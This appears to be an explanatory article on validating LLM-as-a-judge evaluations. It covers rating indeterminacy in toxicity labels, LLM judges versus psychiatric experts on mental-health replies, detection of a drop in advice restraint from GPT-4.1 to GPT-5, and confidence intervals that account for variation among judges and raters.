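A vote doesn't show how many raters could have accepted the other answer. If 60 of 100 people call a reply "not toxic" and 40 call it "toxic", the two groups may firmly disagree. Or all 100 may think either answer is reasonable and have picked one because they had to. The share who consider "toxic" a reasonable answer could be anything from 40% to 100%. Scoring a model against the full label distribution doesn't solve this, because the distribution comes from the same forced choices.

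Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare this forced choice with letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. They prove that researchers can't recover the full set of reasonable answers from the forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options fit, such as to choose "maybe".

The difference can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose that of 100 chatbot replies, 50 are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic and 30 are borderline. For the borderline replies, every rater finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but chooses "not toxic" when allowed only one answer. Judge A accepts the same answers as the raters for all 100 replies, but chooses "toxic" for the borderline ones when allowed only one. Judge B accepts only "not toxic" for the borderline replies, and also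 labels ten of the clearly toxic ones "not toxic".

| Replies on which the judge matches the raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must choose one answer | 70 | 90 |
| Everyone marks all reasonable answers | 100 | 60 |
| Removing every reply that could reasonably be called toxic | 100 | 60 |

The usual validation method would select Judge B, which would leave online 40 replies that a cautious platform wants to remove. If a more permissive platform removed only the replies for which "toxic" is the sole reasonable answer, Judge A's full answers would again give the right decision on all 100 replies, and Judge B's would on 90.

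Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the ranking was based on forced choices. When it was based on all reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions. On a fluency task, choosing the judge by one standard agreement measure, rather than choosing the least biased judge, increased the error in the estimated share of fluent texts by 28 percentage points.

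These reversals partly depend on assumed human answers. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated what the raters would have marked if they could choose several options. To do this, they had to assume a probability that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of possible values from the LLM judges, which had answered in both formats. On the 60–40 reply, a probability of 0.3 would mean that 58% of people accept "toxic" (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), so a platform that acts on majorities would change its decision. The study shows that rankings can reverse under plausible assumptions, but not how often they would with real human answers. It also uses the same probability for every item in a task, although people are presumably more open to a second answer on borderline texts.

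The remedy takes fairly little work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend instructions that cover uncertain cases or, failing that, asking raters to mark every reasonable answer, which may take raters more effort. For existing datasets, they got good results in simulations when only 100 items had both forced choices and answers marking every reasonable option. If only forced choices are available, they recommend a particular form of K-L divergence, which selected nearly as good judges until the probability of accepting a second answer reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

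### Replies about mental health

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compares four LLM judges with three experts who have psychiatric training. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has ten replies to each of 1,000 counselling conversations, one from a human and nine from language models. The experts and the LLM judges scored every reply from 1 to 5 on guidance, informativeness, relevance, safety, empathy, helpfulness and understanding.

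Badawi and colleagues measured reliability with two versions of the intraclass correlation, a statistic that compares real differences between the models with differences between their raters. One version measures only whether judges and experts put the models in the same order, and the other also measures whether they use the scale in the same way. If experts give three models 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 while a judge gives them 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0, the first version is 1.00 and the second is 0.33. The judge's higher scores wouldn't matter to a developer choosing between the three models, but they would matter to one who won't release a model that scores below 4.

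The LLM judges systematically gave higher scores than the experts did. Their reliability was strong for guidance and informativeness, less precise for empathy, and in some cases poor for safety and relevance.

Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating reliability. Averaging cancels most of the noise in individual ratings, but the resulting reliability figure measures how well judges rank models. A judge could rank nine models perfectly by average safety and still miss the few replies that endanger somebody. The averages also hide how often the experts disagreed about a particular reply, and that disagreement limits a judge's score when the judge screens replies one at a time.

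Judges and experts may have largely agreed about safety despite the poor result. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, a 2026 human evaluation of nine models on 500 counselling conversations, every model averaged above 4.5 out of 5 for safety. When models score that close together, small differences between raters are enough to lower the intraclass correlation. Suppose judges and experts typically differ by 0.1 points on a model's average, after correcting for one group scoring higher overall. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01), or 0.94. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the raters agree just as closely.

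Badawi and colleagues also had only nine models to compare for each judge, after excluding judges' ratings of their own model families. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations ranged in width from 0.14 to 0.79. The widest are compatible with both poor and excellent reliability.

### Would the instruments notice a real change?

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLM judges can detect changes in emotional support from one model to the next. They tested 49 models from eight families. Each model held short conversations with a simulated user about problems such as grief or loneliness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including restraint in giving advice when the user mainly wants to be heard.

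The score for restraint fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. The qualities are weighted equally, so a loss of 2.44 on one of them lowers the average by just 0.27, and a developer who looked only at the average could easily have missed it. GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 of the 2.44 points.

The direction of the change is well supported. GPT-5 offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, which Huang and colleagues could count without a judge's opinion. When they replaced the simulated user with models from three families, the fall was smaller but still between 1.38 and 2.22 points. The fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was the only one of more than one point among 26 changes between successive model generations.

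It is less clear that people would experience the change as a loss. Huang and colleagues tested their LLM judges on real support conversations between people. The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.85, but their correlation with the participants' own ratings was about 0.40, and a measure that fully accounts for tied ratings gave only 0.15. The researchers note that 0.40 is close to the agreement between people in other studies, about 0.45. But if two interchangeable raters correlate at 0.45, a perfect judge could correlate with either of them at up to √0.45, or about 0.67.

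Huang and colleagues argue that agreement between LLM judges from different companies can establish trust in a measure when human ratings are too noisy to do so. Such agreement shows that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but not that the scores reflect what users value, since LLM judges tend to share errors. Rewriting the scoring rules so that judges counted specific behaviors reduced the differences between strong judges by 85%, but as with human raters, consistent scoring doesn't necessarily mean the rules are right.

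Running the same judge again is even less informative. In this study, scores varied by 0.095 points between repeated runs of one judge and by 1.439 between different judges. Repetition can still be worthwhile when a judge is erratic. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges give inconsistent scores across runs, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that taking the mean of a judge's distribution over scores works better than taking its most likely score. Repeating runs and using the mean both give a more precise estimate of that judge's rating, including any bias.

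### When a confidence interval leaves out the judges

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could recover its restraint if it was told to reflect and validate instead of advising. Three judges scored the same conversations:

| Judge | Improvement in restraint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.46 | 2.71 to 4.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.67 | 1.23 to 2.10 |
| GLM-5 | 1.50 | 0.94 to 2.11 |

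Scores from all three judges showed a clear improvement, but Claude's interval doesn't overlap with either of the others. Each interval covers how much the result might change with other conversations, but not with other judges. An interval that treated these three as a random sample of possible judges would run from about −0.5 to 4.9. Because it includes zero, that interval understates the evidence that the instruction helped, given that scores improved with every judge, but it does reflect how little three judges can establish about the size of the improvement.

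Human raters cause the same problem. Suppose a different panel of five people scores each of two equally good chatbots, and the raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.6 on a five-point scale. The two panels' average strictness will typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, and rating more replies won't reduce that difference. If each panel rates 1,000 replies and the replies' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, an interval for the difference between the chatbots, calculated only from the variation among replies, will be about ±0.05. Anyone relying on that interval will wrongly conclude that one chatbot is better nearly 90% of the time.

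Disagreement can also hide a real gain. Suppose a new chatbot is 0.2 points better than the old one. The standard deviation is 0.6 for raters' strictness, as before, 0.5 for prompt difficulty, and 0.8 for other influences on a single rating. An evaluator has 200 people rate the new chatbot and 200 others rate the old one, each on a different prompt. Even if the estimated gain is exactly 0.2, its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.42, so the evaluator can't rule out zero gain.

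In a paired comparison, 200 people each rate both chatbots' replies to the same prompt. There are still 400 ratings, but a strict rater now lowers both scores and a hard prompt affects both chatbots, so these effects cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The interval narrows to between 0.04 and 0.36, so the gain is now detectable.

Pairing doesn't cancel differences in taste. Some people prefer long, warm replies and others prefer short ones, so a change that pleases one rater may annoy another. If only five people make all the comparisons, their tastes can decide the result. Suppose the gain that people see varies between them by 0.4 and between prompts by 0.5, and each comparison has another 1.0 of random variation. This is how precise two tests with 5,000 comparisons each would be:

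| Design | Interval over prompts only | Interval over prompts and raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 1,000 prompts | ±0.04 | ±0.35 |
| 50 raters, 100 prompts | ±0.10 | ±0.15 |

The first design is less than half as precise as the second for predicting what other people will prefer, and it couldn't reliably detect a gain of 0.2. An evaluator who ignores differences between raters would still choose it, because it would look more than twice as precise.

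Evaluators can calculate the wider interval by resampling. They draw a new panel at random from the existing raters, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and draw a new set of prompts in the same way. They recalculate the difference between the chatbots' scores and repeat the process thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. With only five raters, the interval will still be somewhat too narrow, because five people are too few to show reliably how much tastes vary.
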